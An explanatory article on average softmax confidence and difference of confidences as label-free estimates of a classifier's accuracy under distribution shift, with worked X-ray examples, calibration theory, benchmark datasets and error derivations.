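# Average softmax confidence and difference of confidences as predictors of accuracy under distribution shift

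## Estimating accuracy when the new data have no labels

Average confidence (AC) and difference of confidences (DoC) estimate a classifier's accuracy on unlabeled data. Such estimates are needed because accuracy tends to drop under *distribution shift*, when new data differ systematically from the training data. A classifier assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes, and most modern classifiers also give each class a probability. AC estimates accuracy as the mean, over the new inputs, of the highest class probability. DoC takes the accuracy measured on familiar data and subtracts the drop in that mean from the familiar data to the new data. Both methods take little computation, and both usually overestimate accuracy.

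### A classifier goes to a new hospital

Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, proposed difference of confidences (DoC) and gave the example of an X-ray classifier whose owner wants to use it at a new hospital. The owner has *source data*, which are X-rays with known diagnoses from the classifier's training distribution but held out from training, and *target data*, which are X-rays from the new hospital without diagnoses. The owner wants to know the target accuracy, the share of the new hospital's X-rays that the classifier gets right. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, set up the problem in the same way and stress that the aim is to measure the classifier, not to improve it.

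The obvious way to estimate accuracy on the new images is to pay radiologists to label some of them. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) points out that with 10,000 labelled images, a 95% confidence interval for accuracy extends at most about one percentage point to either side. With 100 images, it extends at most about ten. But expert labelling takes money and time, and the hospital needs new labels if its machines or patients change. Unlabelled images are plentiful, so estimating accuracy from them alone is appealing.

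Garg and colleagues prove that, without assumptions about the shift, no method can recover the target accuracy of an arbitrary classifier, even with perfect knowledge of the source distribution and the target inputs. That knowledge doesn't determine how likely each label is, given the input, in the new setting. For example, the new hospital may send many more hazy images than the old one did, either because more of its patients have pneumonia or because an old machine makes healthy lungs look cloudy. The unlabelled images could be identical in the two cases while the accuracy differs widely. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) has a parallel result for prediction sets, which are short lists of classes meant to contain the right one. Under unrestricted shift, source labels and unlabelled target inputs are not enough to settle the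 question, but a labelled sample of target data is.

Every label-free estimate of accuracy rests on an assumption, and AC and DoC rest on assumptions about confidence. Researchers continue to work on the problem despite this. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) also uses a trained model, a labelled source dataset and an unlabelled test dataset to estimate the model's accuracy on the test data.

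### Logits, softmax and confidence

For each input, a neural network with $K$ classes computes $K$ raw scores $z_1, \dots, z_K$, the *logits*. They can be any real numbers. The *softmax* function turns them into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} \exp(z_j)}.$$

Say the X-ray classifier has three classes, pneumonia, collapsed lung and no finding, and computes the logits 2, 1 and 0 for some image. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, with a sum of 11.11, and dividing each by the sum gives the probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The prediction is pneumonia. The *confidence* is the largest of the three probabilities:

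$$\hat{p} = \max_k p_k = 0.665.$$

Softmax probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged. The lowest possible confidence is one divided by the number of classes, which is 1/3 for three classes and 0.001 for a thousand.

Nothing in these formulas guarantees that the classifier is right 66.5% of the time when its confidence is 0.665. *Calibration* is the name for that further property. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write perfect calibration as

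$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{p} = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p \text{ between 0 and 1},$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class and $Y$ the true one. Of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, then, 80 should be right. In the X-ray example, take 200 images that all have confidence 0.665. A calibrated classifier gets about 133 of them right. If it gets only 110 right, it is overconfident at that level.

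Guo and colleagues found that the networks of their day were often badly calibrated. They sorted predictions into bins by confidence and averaged the absolute gap between accuracy and mean confidence across bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. The average gap was typically between 4 and 10 percentage points, though it was 16.5 points for one 110-layer network.

Their favoured remedy was *temperature scaling*, which divides all logits by a single positive number $T$ before the softmax:

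$$\hat{q} = \max_k \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

With $T = 2$, the logits 2, 1 and 0 become 1, 0.5 and 0. The probabilities become 0.506, 0.307 and 0.186, and confidence falls from 0.665 to 0.506. With $T = 0.5$, confidence would rise to 0.867. Changing the temperature does not change the order of the classes, so predictions and accuracy stay the same.

The owner chooses the $T$ that minimises the average of $-\log$ of the probability given to the true class, using labelled data that the network did not train on. In the X-ray example, going from $T = 1$ to $T = 2$ raises this loss from 0.41 to 0.68 if the true class is pneumonia, but lowers it from 1.41 to 1.18 if the true class is a collapsed lung. A classifier that is confidently wrong often enough therefore gets a temperature above one. On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, fitting this single number cut the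 calibration error of a 152-layer network from 5.5 points to 1.9.

Temperature scaling assumes, as Guo and colleagues state, that the fitting and test data come from the same distribution. The new hospital's data come from a different distribution, so a temperature fitted on source data may still help there but is not guaranteed to.

### One prediction and a whole dataset

Guillory and colleagues distinguish their task, estimating a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset, from research on calibration, which judges confidence case by case. A doctor looking at one X-ray wants to know whether to trust that prediction, while the classifier's owner wants to know its accuracy over thousands of X-rays. Confidence can work well for one of these purposes and badly for the other.

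Average confidence can match accuracy even when every individual confidence is wrong. Suppose a classifier labels 100 X-rays, with confidence 0.9 on half of them and 0.5 on the other half, and gets 35 right in each half. Its accuracy is 70% in both halves, so every confidence is off by 20 points. But the average confidence is 0.70, the same as the overall accuracy, because the overconfidence in one half cancels the underconfidence in the other.

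If the classifier gets 60 of another 100 right, with a confidence of 0.95 on each right answer and 0.85 on each wrong one, the doctor can avoid every mistake by trusting only the answers above 0.9. But the average confidence is 0.91, while the accuracy is 60%. The *confidence gap*, average confidence minus true accuracy, is therefore 31 points, compared with zero in the first set. So a classifier's confidence may be an excellent guide to which answers are wrong even when its average confidence is far from its accuracy.

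### Size and direction of the error

An estimate for one target dataset has a *signed error*, the estimate minus the truth, which is positive when the estimate is too high. For AC the signed error is simply the confidence gap. To compare methods over $m$ target datasets, most papers drop the sign and report the *mean absolute error* (MAE):

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} \left|\hat{a}_j - a_j\right|,$$

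where $a_j$ is the true accuracy on dataset $j$ and $\hat{a}_j$ the estimate. Garg and colleagues give it in percentage points and Guillory and colleagues as a fraction, so that 0.05 in the older paper means five points.

MAE doesn't show whether a method tends to overestimate accuracy, which would give the hospital false reassurance. Suppose the true accuracies on four target datasets are 70, 60, 50 and 40%. One method estimates 80, 70, 60 and 50%, and another estimates 80, 50, 60 and 30%. Both have an MAE of ten points. The first is ten points too high every time, so subtracting ten points would correct it. The second has a mean signed error of zero, and adding or subtracting a constant would not reduce its MAE. Showing that an estimator overestimates accuracy requires signed errors or a plot of estimates against true values.

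### The datasets

Most of the evidence on AC and DoC comes from image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 classes, or CIFAR-10, which has 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes. Researchers run the trained classifier on a related labelled dataset, estimate its accuracy without using the labels, and then use the labels to check the estimate.

Some of the target datasets are made by *corruption*, in which a program alters existing images. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage to ImageNet's validation images, each at five levels of severity. They added four more kinds for tuning. Later papers often use all 19, which makes 95 target datasets. CIFAR-10-C was made the same way from CIFAR-10. Both keep the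 classes of the original dataset.

Others are *natural shifts*, which come from how people gathered the data:

- ImageNet-V2 is an attempt by Recht and colleagues to repeat the making of ImageNet's validation set with fresh photographs from the same website. It comes in three versions of 10,000 images, ten for each of the 1,000 classes.
- ImageNet-Vid-Robust consists of video frames. Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2019), in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?*, chose 1,109 frames and had people confirm which neighbouring frames looked alike. A classifier's confidence can change a good deal between two frames that a person can hardly distinguish. The dataset has 30 broad classes, which cover 293 of ImageNet's.
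- ImageNet-Rendition, or ImageNet-R, shows objects in artistic renditions, for 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-Sketch contains hand-drawn sketches. Garg and colleagues use it both with the full ImageNet label list and cut down to the 200 classes of ImageNet-R. The supplement of Guillory and colleagues describes it as a 200-class set, which does not fit the full version.

ImageNet-A consists of unaltered photographs, but Guillory and colleagues exclude it from their group of natural shifts because its creators used a classifier's predictions to select images that would lower the accuracy of ImageNet classifiers.

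WILDS collects distribution shifts from practical applications. Garg and colleagues use four of its datasets: satellite images from other years and regions, microscope images of cells from other experimental batches, Amazon reviews by new reviewers, and online comments that mention particular demographic groups. They also use all four versions of BREEDS, which are Entity-13, Entity-30, Living-17 and Nonliving-26. BREEDS merges ImageNet classes into broader ones and puts different subclasses of each into the training and test sets. For example, a classifier might learn "dog" from terriers and spaniels and then be tested only on huskies.

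If the target data contain only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, accuracy on all of ImageNet is the wrong starting point, because those 200 may be easier or harder to classify than the rest. Guillory and colleagues measure source accuracy on only the shared classes and use the highest probability among those classes as the confidence.

### Assuming that nothing has changed

The simplest estimate ignores the target data altogether. It takes the accuracy on source data and assumes that the same figure holds in the new place:

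$$\hat{a}_{\text{target}} = a_{\text{source}}.$$

One estimate of a classifier's accuracy on new data is its accuracy on the original test data. People use this estimate whenever they quote a benchmark score as if it described a classifier in use. Its signed error equals the drop in accuracy, so it provides a baseline for judging more complex methods.

In 2021, Guillory and colleagues found that average softmax confidence predicted the accuracy of ImageNet networks poorly. Averaged over twelve networks, its error was 23 percentage points on the natural shifts and 33 on corruptions. On ImageNet-A it overestimated accuracy by 87 points, so the true accuracy was at most 13%. The error on natural shifts varied little between networks, from 20 to 26 points. The error on corruptions ranged from 20 points, for a network whose training included artificially altered images, to 42 for VGG-19, an older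 design.

The average of 23 also covers very different shifts. When Recht and colleagues ran a large set of classifiers on the three versions of ImageNet-V2, accuracy changed by −11.8, −3.2 and +2.1 points on average. All three versions have correct labels and draw on the same pool of photographs, but they differ in the share of paid annotators who agreed that an image showed its class, which averaged 73% in the first version, 85% in the second and 93% in the third. The images in the third version were easier than the old ones, so assuming no change underestimated accuracy by about two points.

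## Average confidence as an estimate of accuracy

For $n$ target images $x_1, \dots, x_n$, average confidence (AC) is

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_k p_k(x_i),$$

where $p_k(x_i)$ is the softmax probability of class $k$ for image $x_i$. Say the new hospital sends five X-rays:

| X-ray | Pneumonia | Collapsed lung | No finding | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.92 |
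| 2 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 5 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.45 |

The confidences add up to 3.75, so AC is 0.75 and the estimated accuracy is 75%. If a radiologist later finds that four of the five predictions were right, the confidence gap is −5 points. If only three were right, it is +15.

### From ranking single predictions to averaging them

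Maximum softmax probability was first used in this literature to sort individual predictions. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) used low confidence as a sign that a classifier had got an input wrong or that the input came from outside the training distribution. They scored this baseline mainly by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right prediction has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. The baseline reached 97% on MNIST (handwritten digits), 93% on CIFAR-10 and 87% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes. It was still hard to beat five years later, according to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021).

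But Hendrycks and Gimpel also warned that softmax probability is "a misleading confidence proxy when viewed in isolation". Their MNIST classifier's mean confidence was 86% on the digits it got wrong and 91% on images of random noise, even though confidence separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%. No digit is the right answer for an image of noise, so using mean confidence to estimate accuracy on those images would have given 91% when the true accuracy was zero. Hendrycks and Gimpel attributed the high values to the exponential in the softmax, which can turn small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities.

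In *To Annotate or Not?*, Elsahar and Gallé (2019) trained sentiment classifiers and part-of-speech taggers on one kind of text and ran them on others, such as reviews of a different type of product. For each pair of text types, they computed the fall in mean confidence, with and without temperature scaling, and fitted a regression to predict the fall in accuracy from it. *Estimating Generalization under Distribution Shifts via Domain-Invariant Representations* (2020) tested the fall in mean confidence as an estimate of error on new data and found that it was far too low.

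In 2021, Guillory and colleagues used average confidence as a direct estimate of accuracy, for comparison with their own method. They called it a natural but overly optimistic predictor. Its average error was 9.2 points on natural shifts and 7.6 on corruptions. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave errors of 23 and 33 points on the same kinds of data.

Other researchers adopted the same comparison, mostly without saying why. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, call AC the "de facto baseline" and complain that nobody had properly worked out its theory. They trace it to Hendrycks and Gimpel, though that paper averaged confidences mainly to show how misleading they were. AC has since come into commercial use. NannyML, an open-source library for monitoring deployed models, produces the same accuracy estimates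 under another name. In late 2026, *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* still listed AC among the most widely used approaches and repeated the familiar warning that it tends to overestimate performance when the data shift.

### When the estimate is exact

AC has the right expected value if the classifier is calibrated on the target data. Let $C$ be 1 when a prediction is right and 0 when it is wrong. Calibration then means that $\mathbb{E}[C \mid \hat p] = \hat p$. Averaging both sides over the target distribution gives

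$$\mathbb{E}[\hat p] = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbb{E}[C \mid \hat p]\big] = \mathbb{E}[C] = \text{accuracy}.$$

If a calibrated classifier has confidence 0.9 on 600 images and 0.6 on another 400, it gets about 540 of the first group and 240 of the second right. Its accuracy is therefore about 780 out of 1,000, or 0.78, which matches its average confidence (AC).

Under this assumption, the size of the shift doesn't matter. Kivimäki and colleagues checked this with simulated predictions, drawing a confidence for each prediction and making the prediction correct with that probability. They gradually reduced the share of high confidences, which lowered accuracy from 89.7% to 83.8%. AC followed the decline with no systematic error, in batches of 100 and of 500 predictions.

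Every expectation in the derivation is over target data, but the owner can check calibration only on source data. Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, prove the same identity separately for the "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts of classifiers that screen chatbot traffic. They note that it holds "within calibration, not through drift".

Calibration is also more than AC needs, because only the two means have to agree. Let $a$ be the accuracy, $c_R$ the mean confidence on right answers and $c_W$ the mean confidence on wrong ones. Then

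$$\text{AC} - a = (1-a)\,c_W - a\,(1-c_R).$$

The difference between average confidence (AC) and accuracy is one term minus another. The first term is the error rate times the mean confidence on wrong answers, and the second is the accuracy times the mean shortfall from 100% confidence on right answers. AC is exact when the two are equal. The CIFAR-100 classifier of Hendrycks and Gimpel had an error rate of 20.7% and a mean confidence of 66% on its errors, so the first term was 13.7 points. For AC to be exact, its mean confidence on right answers would have had to be about 83%. Their MNIST classifier had a higher mean confidence on errors, 86%, but the first term was only 1.5 points because the error rate was 1.7%.

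Two means can agree by luck, and the luck may not travel. Take a classifier that is right 80% of the time when its confidence is 0.9 and 60% of the time when its confidence is 0.5. If half the images fall at each level, AC and accuracy are both 0.7. Now let a share $w$ of the images fall at the higher level:

$$\text{AC} = 0.5 + 0.4w, \qquad a = 0.6 + 0.2w, \qquad \text{AC} - a = 0.2\,(w - 0.5).$$

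With $w = 0.8$, AC is 82% and accuracy is 76%. With $w = 0.2$, AC is 58% and accuracy is 64%. The classifier is unchanged, and so is its chance of being right at each level, but the errors at the two levels no longer cancel.

Ordinary temperature scaling minimises a loss over individual predictions. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, describe a version for estimating accuracy, which picks the temperature that brings average confidence on source data as close as possible to source accuracy. Average confidence then matches accuracy, or nearly so, on source data. But as they point out, a classifier trained mostly on common classes tends to be overconfident when it predicts those classes and underconfident when it predicts rare ones. A single temperature can match the overall means while making the mismatch between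 classes worse, and the error then returns on a target dataset with a different mix of classes. To correct this, they fit a separate temperature for each class.

### Hard cases

A classifier that assigns confidence 0.7 to every image and gets 70% of source images right is perfectly calibrated on source data. If its accuracy falls to 50% on images from a new hospital, its average confidence (AC) is still 70%. AC is then no better an estimate than the source accuracy, and calibration on source data does not reveal the problem.

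A real classifier's average confidence (AC) can stay high even when its accuracy collapses. *Defensive Perception* (2023) took a classifier trained on upright MNIST digits and tested it on digits rotated by up to 90 degrees. Its performance fell by over 90%, but its confidence fell by only 14%. If both began near 100%, AC would have ended around 86% and accuracy below 10%.

Perfect ranking doesn't guarantee a good AC either. The earlier classifier that got 60 of 100 X-rays right, with confidence 0.95 on right answers and 0.85 on wrong ones, has an AUROC of 100% but an AC of 91%. With confidences of 0.70 and 0.45 instead, AC would be exactly 60%, and with 0.40 and 0.35 it would be 38%. Rescaling the confidences without changing their order can change AC but not AUROC, so the good detection scores of Hendrycks and Gimpel are no evidence that mean confidence is a good estimate of accuracy. A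 scale that makes AC match accuracy on one dataset may also fail on another. If the classifier with confidences 0.70 and 0.45 gets only 40 of 100 new images right, AC is 55%.

In practice, the most important case is a classifier calibrated only on source data. Such a classifier can lose its calibration under *covariate shift*, in which the mix of inputs changes but the chance of each label, given the input, stays the same. Kivimäki and colleagues showed this in a simulation. Each point had two coordinates, and the chance of each of two labels depended on the point's distance from a circle. They trained logistic regression, which can only separate the labels with a straight line, on data with 80% easy points and 20% hard ones, then calibrated it on 25,000 more points. On fresh data with the same mix, it was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.1% and an accuracy of 80.1%.

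They then raised the share of hard points to 60% without changing the labeling rule. Accuracy fell to 51.8%, and AC was off by 26.8 points, so its estimate was about 79%. The accuracies at the different mixes imply that the classifier got about 94% of easy points and 24% of hard ones right. But its confidence was nearly the same on both, so a confidence of 0.8 matched its accuracy only at the original mix. Calibration compares a confidence with the average accuracy over all inputs that share it, and a shift can change which inputs those are.

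AC worked much better on the same data for more flexible classifiers, which could learn the circle. For two kinds of boosted decision trees, accuracy fell from 92% to 87%, and AC stayed within about one point of it on average in batches of 500. Across all seven kinds of classifier and all the mixes, AC's error after calibration had a correlation of 0.99 with the calibration error on the shifted data. The correlation would probably be lower with photographs, since these were simple artificial data with two features. The result still supports the theory that calibration on the target determines whether AC works.

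Calibrating on source data can even worsen calibration on the target. In a simulation in *Distribution-free binary classification* (2020), a random forest had a calibration error of about 0.023 under covariate shift. Calibrating it without allowing for the shift raised the error to 0.047, while giving more weight to source points that resembled target points lowered it to 0.017. *Unsupervised Calibration under Covariate Shift* (2020) also found that source calibration could leave a classifier worse calibrated on the target than no calibration. According to Garg and colleagues, the main weakness of estimates that rely on calibration is that deep networks calibrated on source data are seldom calibrated on other distributions.

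### Sampling error

AC also varies by chance, depending on which target images happen to be in the sample. Because confidences lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality limits this variation without any assumption about how they are distributed. For $n$ independently drawn images,

$$P\big(|\text{AC} - \mathbb{E}[\text{AC}]| \ge \varepsilon\big) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\varepsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40/(2n)}$. With at least 95% probability, AC lies within 13.6 points of its expected value for 100 images, 4.3 points for 1,000 and 1.4 points for 10,000. These margins are wider than necessary because confidence can't fall below $1/K$ with $K$ classes. Accounting for this multiplies them by $1 - 1/K$, which gives 2.9 points for three classes and 1,000 images. Kivimäki and colleagues show that the variance of AC is at most $1/(4n)$, so its standard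 deviation is at most 1.6 points for 1,000 images. Several X-rays of the same patient are not independent, so they provide less information than the same number of independent images.

All of this concerns the distance between AC and its own expected value. The distance from that expected value to the true accuracy is bias, which more unlabelled data does not reduce. In the circle simulation, ten thousand unlabelled examples would put AC within 1.4 percentage points of about 79%, but the true accuracy is 52%. A hundred labelled examples, with a margin of error of about ten percentage points, would give a far better estimate of accuracy than a million unlabelled ones.

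The accuracy on a particular batch also varies by chance. If the classifier is calibrated and its errors are independent, each prediction is correct with its own probability $\hat p_i$, and the number of correct predictions follows a *Poisson binomial distribution* with mean $\sum \hat p_i$ and variance $\sum \hat p_i(1-\hat p_i)$. For the five X-rays in the table, the mean is 3.75 correct predictions and the standard deviation is 0.88, or nearly 18 percentage points of accuracy. Kivimäki and colleagues use this distribution to put an interval around AC. They ran 10,000 trials for each batch size from 100 to 500, using simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction, and their 95% intervals contained the batch's true accuracy about 95% of the time.

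Such an interval does not account for miscalibration. For a batch of 500 points in the circle simulation, it would extend at most about four percentage points on either side of 79%.

### When the target has fewer classes

For target datasets with only some of the classifier's classes, such as ImageNet-R, Guillory and colleagues take the maximum only over the shared classes, $S$:

$$\text{AC}_S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{k \in S} p_k(x_i).$$

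Suppose the new hospital sends patients with collapsed lungs elsewhere, and the classifier gives one of its X-rays probabilities of 0.50 for collapsed lung, 0.40 for pneumonia and 0.10 for no finding. Without the restriction, the classifier predicts collapsed lung, which can't be right, and this adds 0.50 to the sum. The restriction changes the prediction to pneumonia and the confidence to 0.40. Because it changes the predictions as well as the confidences, $\text{AC}_S$ should be compared with the accuracy of the restricted predictions.

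The formula keeps the original probabilities, which no longer add up to one over the remaining classes. Rescaling them would turn 0.40 into 0.40/0.50 = 0.80. If the three probabilities were the true chances, and the new hospital's patients differed only in having no cases of collapsed lung, 0.80 would be the right chance of pneumonia and 0.40 would be much too low. The unscaled version can therefore lower AC and hide some of its usual overestimate. Researchers who handle this step differently can get quite different values of AC from the same network and images.

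Restricting the maximum to shared classes handles classes missing from the target, but not target classes missing from the classifier. Guillory and colleagues evaluate only target images whose true class is on the shared list, which is easy with a labelled benchmark. A hospital can't exclude patients with an unlisted disease before it knows which patients have one. Their X-rays count towards AC, but the classifier can't label them correctly. If these X-rays make up a tenth of the images and have a mean confidence of 0.7, they contribute seven percentage points to the confidence gap.

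## Correcting the estimate by the change in confidence

The owner of a classifier has labelled source data, so the confidence gap there is known before the classifier goes anywhere new. AC ignores this information. Plain difference of confidences (plain DoC) uses it, by taking the source accuracy and subtracting the fall in average confidence from source to target:

$$\text{DoC} = a_S - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T),$$

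where $a_S$ is the source accuracy and $\text{AC}_S$ and $\text{AC}_T$ are the average confidences on source and target data.

Suppose the X-ray classifier gets 76% of source images right with an average confidence of 80%, and its average confidence at the new hospital is 62%. Confidence has fallen by 18 points, so plain DoC subtracts 18 points from 76% and estimates an accuracy of 58%. If the true accuracy there is 50%, the plain DoC estimate is 8 points too high, and the AC estimate of 62% is 12 points too high.

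The source images have to be ones the classifier did not train on. A large network can get nearly all its training images right with nearly full confidence. If the calculation used those images, it would start from an accuracy close to 100%, and the confidence gap would look close to zero.

### Average confidence minus a constant

Rearranging the formula gives

$$\text{DoC} = \text{AC}_T - (\text{AC}_S - a_S) = \text{AC}_T - g_S,$$

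where $g_S$ is the source confidence gap. In the example, that is 62 − 4 = 58%. Plain DoC is therefore average confidence with a constant correction, and the constant comes entirely from source data. For a single classifier and a fixed list of classes, plain DoC and AC rank target datasets in the same order and have the same correlation with true accuracy. They differ only in level.

If the target has only some of the classes, the owner has to recompute the constant from source images of those classes. This can remove some of the distortion that restricting the classes causes in AC, because leaving out classes lowers confidence on the source images too.

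Li and colleagues subtract $g_S$ from each confidence before averaging. This gives the same estimate as plain DoC unless corrected values are clipped to the range from 0 to 1, which they note may be necessary. With a source gap of −5 points, for instance, a confidence of 0.98 becomes 1.03.

They also propose a separate correction for each predicted class. Suppose the classifier's pneumonia predictions have a mean confidence of 90% and are right 80% of the time, while its collapsed-lung predictions have a mean confidence of 60% and are right 70% of the time. If nine in ten source predictions are pneumonia, mean confidence exceeds accuracy by 8 points overall. Suppose the predictions at the new hospital are split evenly between the two classes, with the same confidence and accuracy for each. AC and the true accuracy are then both 75%, but plain DoC subtracts 8 points and gives 67%. Subtracting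 10 points from the pneumonia confidences and adding 10 to the collapsed-lung confidences gives the correct 75%. This version still assumes that the gap between confidence and accuracy stays constant within each predicted class.

### The error of plain DoC

Let $a_T$ be the true target accuracy and $g_T = \text{AC}_T - a_T$ the target confidence gap. Then

$$\text{DoC} - a_T = \text{AC}_T - g_S - a_T = g_T - g_S.$$

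The error of plain DoC equals the change in the confidence gap from source to target data. The estimate is exact if the gap stays the same, too high if it grows and too low if it shrinks. The size of the gap does not matter, so a classifier with a gap of 30 points on both datasets gets an exact estimate. If a classifier is perfectly calibrated on source data but has a gap of 10 points on target data, its estimate is 10 points too high.

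The table keeps the source figures and the target AC of 62% from the example and varies the true accuracy at the new hospital.

| True target accuracy | Target confidence gap | Error of AC | Error of plain DoC | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 | +12 | +8 | +26 |
| 58% | 4 | +4 | 0 | +18 |
| 60% | 2 | +2 | −2 | +16 |
| 61% | 1 | +1 | −3 | +15 |

When the source gap is positive, plain DoC beats AC if the target gap is more than half the source gap. If the target gap is larger than the source gap, plain DoC reduces the error by exactly the source gap, however severe the shift. Here it removes 4 of AC's 12 points of error. If the true accuracy were 20%, AC would overestimate it by 42 points and plain DoC by 38. The correction therefore helps little when a classifier is badly overconfident only on the new data.

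Writing the error in terms of the two falls makes the comparison with source accuracy easier:

$$\text{DoC} - a_T = (a_S - a_T) - (\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T).$$

The error of plain DoC is the fall in accuracy minus the fall in confidence. When accuracy has fallen, plain DoC gives a better estimate than assuming no change in accuracy if confidence has also fallen, but by less than twice as much as accuracy. In the example, confidence fell by 18 points and accuracy by 26, so plain DoC predicted about two thirds of the drop in accuracy.

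The source gap is estimated from a limited number of images. For a classifier that is roughly calibrated and about 76% accurate, its standard error is at most about 1.9 points with 500 source images and 0.4 points with 10,000. With 500 images, the true gap could easily be 1 or 7 points when the measured gap is 4. Testing on more target datasets doesn't average this error out, because every estimate uses the same source gap, so the error shifts them all in the same direction.

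### What has to stay the same

AC is exact if predictions with confidence $p$ are right with probability $p$ on target data. Plain DoC allows that probability to be off by a constant. More generally, suppose that a prediction with confidence $p$ is right with probability $\alpha + \beta p$ on both source and target data. Averaging over each dataset gives

$$a_S = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AC}_S, \qquad a_T = \alpha + \beta\,\text{AC}_T,$$

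so accuracy falls $\beta$ times as far as average confidence does, and

$$\text{DoC} - a_T = (\beta - 1)(\text{AC}_S - \text{AC}_T).$$

Plain DoC is exact if $\beta = 1$, whatever the value of $\alpha$. Calibration is the special case where $\alpha = 0$ as well. If $\beta$ is above 1, plain DoC overestimates accuracy whenever confidence falls. With $\alpha = -0.2$ and $\beta = 1.2$, a source AC of 80% corresponds to an accuracy of 76%, as in the X-ray example, and a target AC of 62% corresponds to an accuracy of 54.4%. Plain DoC estimates the target accuracy as 58%, which is 3.6 points too high.

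If $\beta$ is below 1, the correction can make the estimate worse. In the earlier example, $\beta$ is 0.5 because the classifier is right 80% of the time at confidence 0.9 and 60% of the time at confidence 0.5. If 80% of source images and 20% of target images fall at the higher level, AC drops from 82% to 58%, while accuracy drops only from 76% to 64%. AC alone is then 6 points too low on the target. Plain DoC subtracts the 6 points by which AC exceeded accuracy on the source and gives 52%, which is 12 points too low. The correction doubles the error because the gap between AC and accuracy changes sign from source to target.

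Subtracting a constant also can't correct for a badly chosen temperature. An equal amount added to every confidence cancels out of the formula, but changing the temperature changes the size of the drop in confidence. Suppose a two-class classifier's logits differ by 2 on every source image and by 1 on every target image. At a temperature of 1, its average confidence falls from 88% to 73%, or by 15 points. At a temperature of 2, it falls from 73% to 62%, or by 11 points. With a source accuracy of 80%, plain DoC would estimate the target accuracy as 65% at the first temperature and 69% at the second, although the classifier's predictions are identical.

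### Can the owner check the assumption?

The gap between average confidence and accuracy on the target data can't be calculated without labels, because it depends on the unknown target accuracy. If the classifier gets 58% right at one new hospital and 50% at another, but its confidences are the same at both and average 62%, plain DoC estimates 58% accuracy for both.

*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), a paper on language models that act as judges, derives a lower bound on miscalibration on new data from a known change in accuracy. The average miscalibration on the target is at least the size of the change in accuracy, minus the size of the change in mean confidence, minus the size of the source gap. In the X-ray example, this gives a minimum of 26 − 18 − 4 = 4 points. The actual miscalibration is at least 12 points, because the target gap is 12. The bound is loose here because it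 allows for a source gap in either direction.

Computing the bound requires target accuracy, so it can't be used as a check without target labels. Even when the accuracy difference is known, it doesn't determine the calibration error. The paper constructs two targets with the same distribution of scores and the same accuracy difference from the source. The same scores, calibrated on the source, have a calibration error of zero on one target and 50 points on the other. Without target labels, no procedure can guarantee calibration on the target, just as none can guarantee an accuracy estimate. The paper proves that for some pairs of targets that can't be told apart without labels, any procedure has a calibration error of at least 25 points on one of them.

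Labelling some target images would show whether the gap has grown, but plain DoC would then be less useful. A hundred labelled images would be too few to reliably detect the growth from 4 to 12 points in the example. A thousand would reduce the margin of error on the target gap to about three points, but they could also be used to estimate the accuracy itself about as precisely.

### When the two estimates coincide

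Plain DoC and AC differ by the source gap, so they are identical when source AC equals source accuracy. Temperature scaling is meant to calibrate the classifier on source data, but it minimises log loss, and source AC need not equal source accuracy at the minimum.

Guo and colleagues derive the condition that it does satisfy. On the fitting data, the average logit of the true class equals the average logit weighted by the scaled probabilities:

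$$\sum_i z_i^{(y_i)} = \sum_i \sum_k z_i^{(k)} q_i^{(k)},$$

where $y_i$ is the true class of image $i$, $z_i^{(k)}$ its logit for class $k$ and $q_i^{(k)}$ the probability of that class after scaling. With two classes, this simplifies to

$$\sum_i m_i\,(C_i - \hat q_i) = 0,$$

where $m_i$ is the difference between the larger and the smaller logit, $\hat q_i$ is the scaled confidence and $C_i$ is 1 for a right prediction and 0 for a wrong one. Without the factor $m_i$, the condition would make average confidence equal to accuracy. With it, predictions with a large difference between logits count for more.

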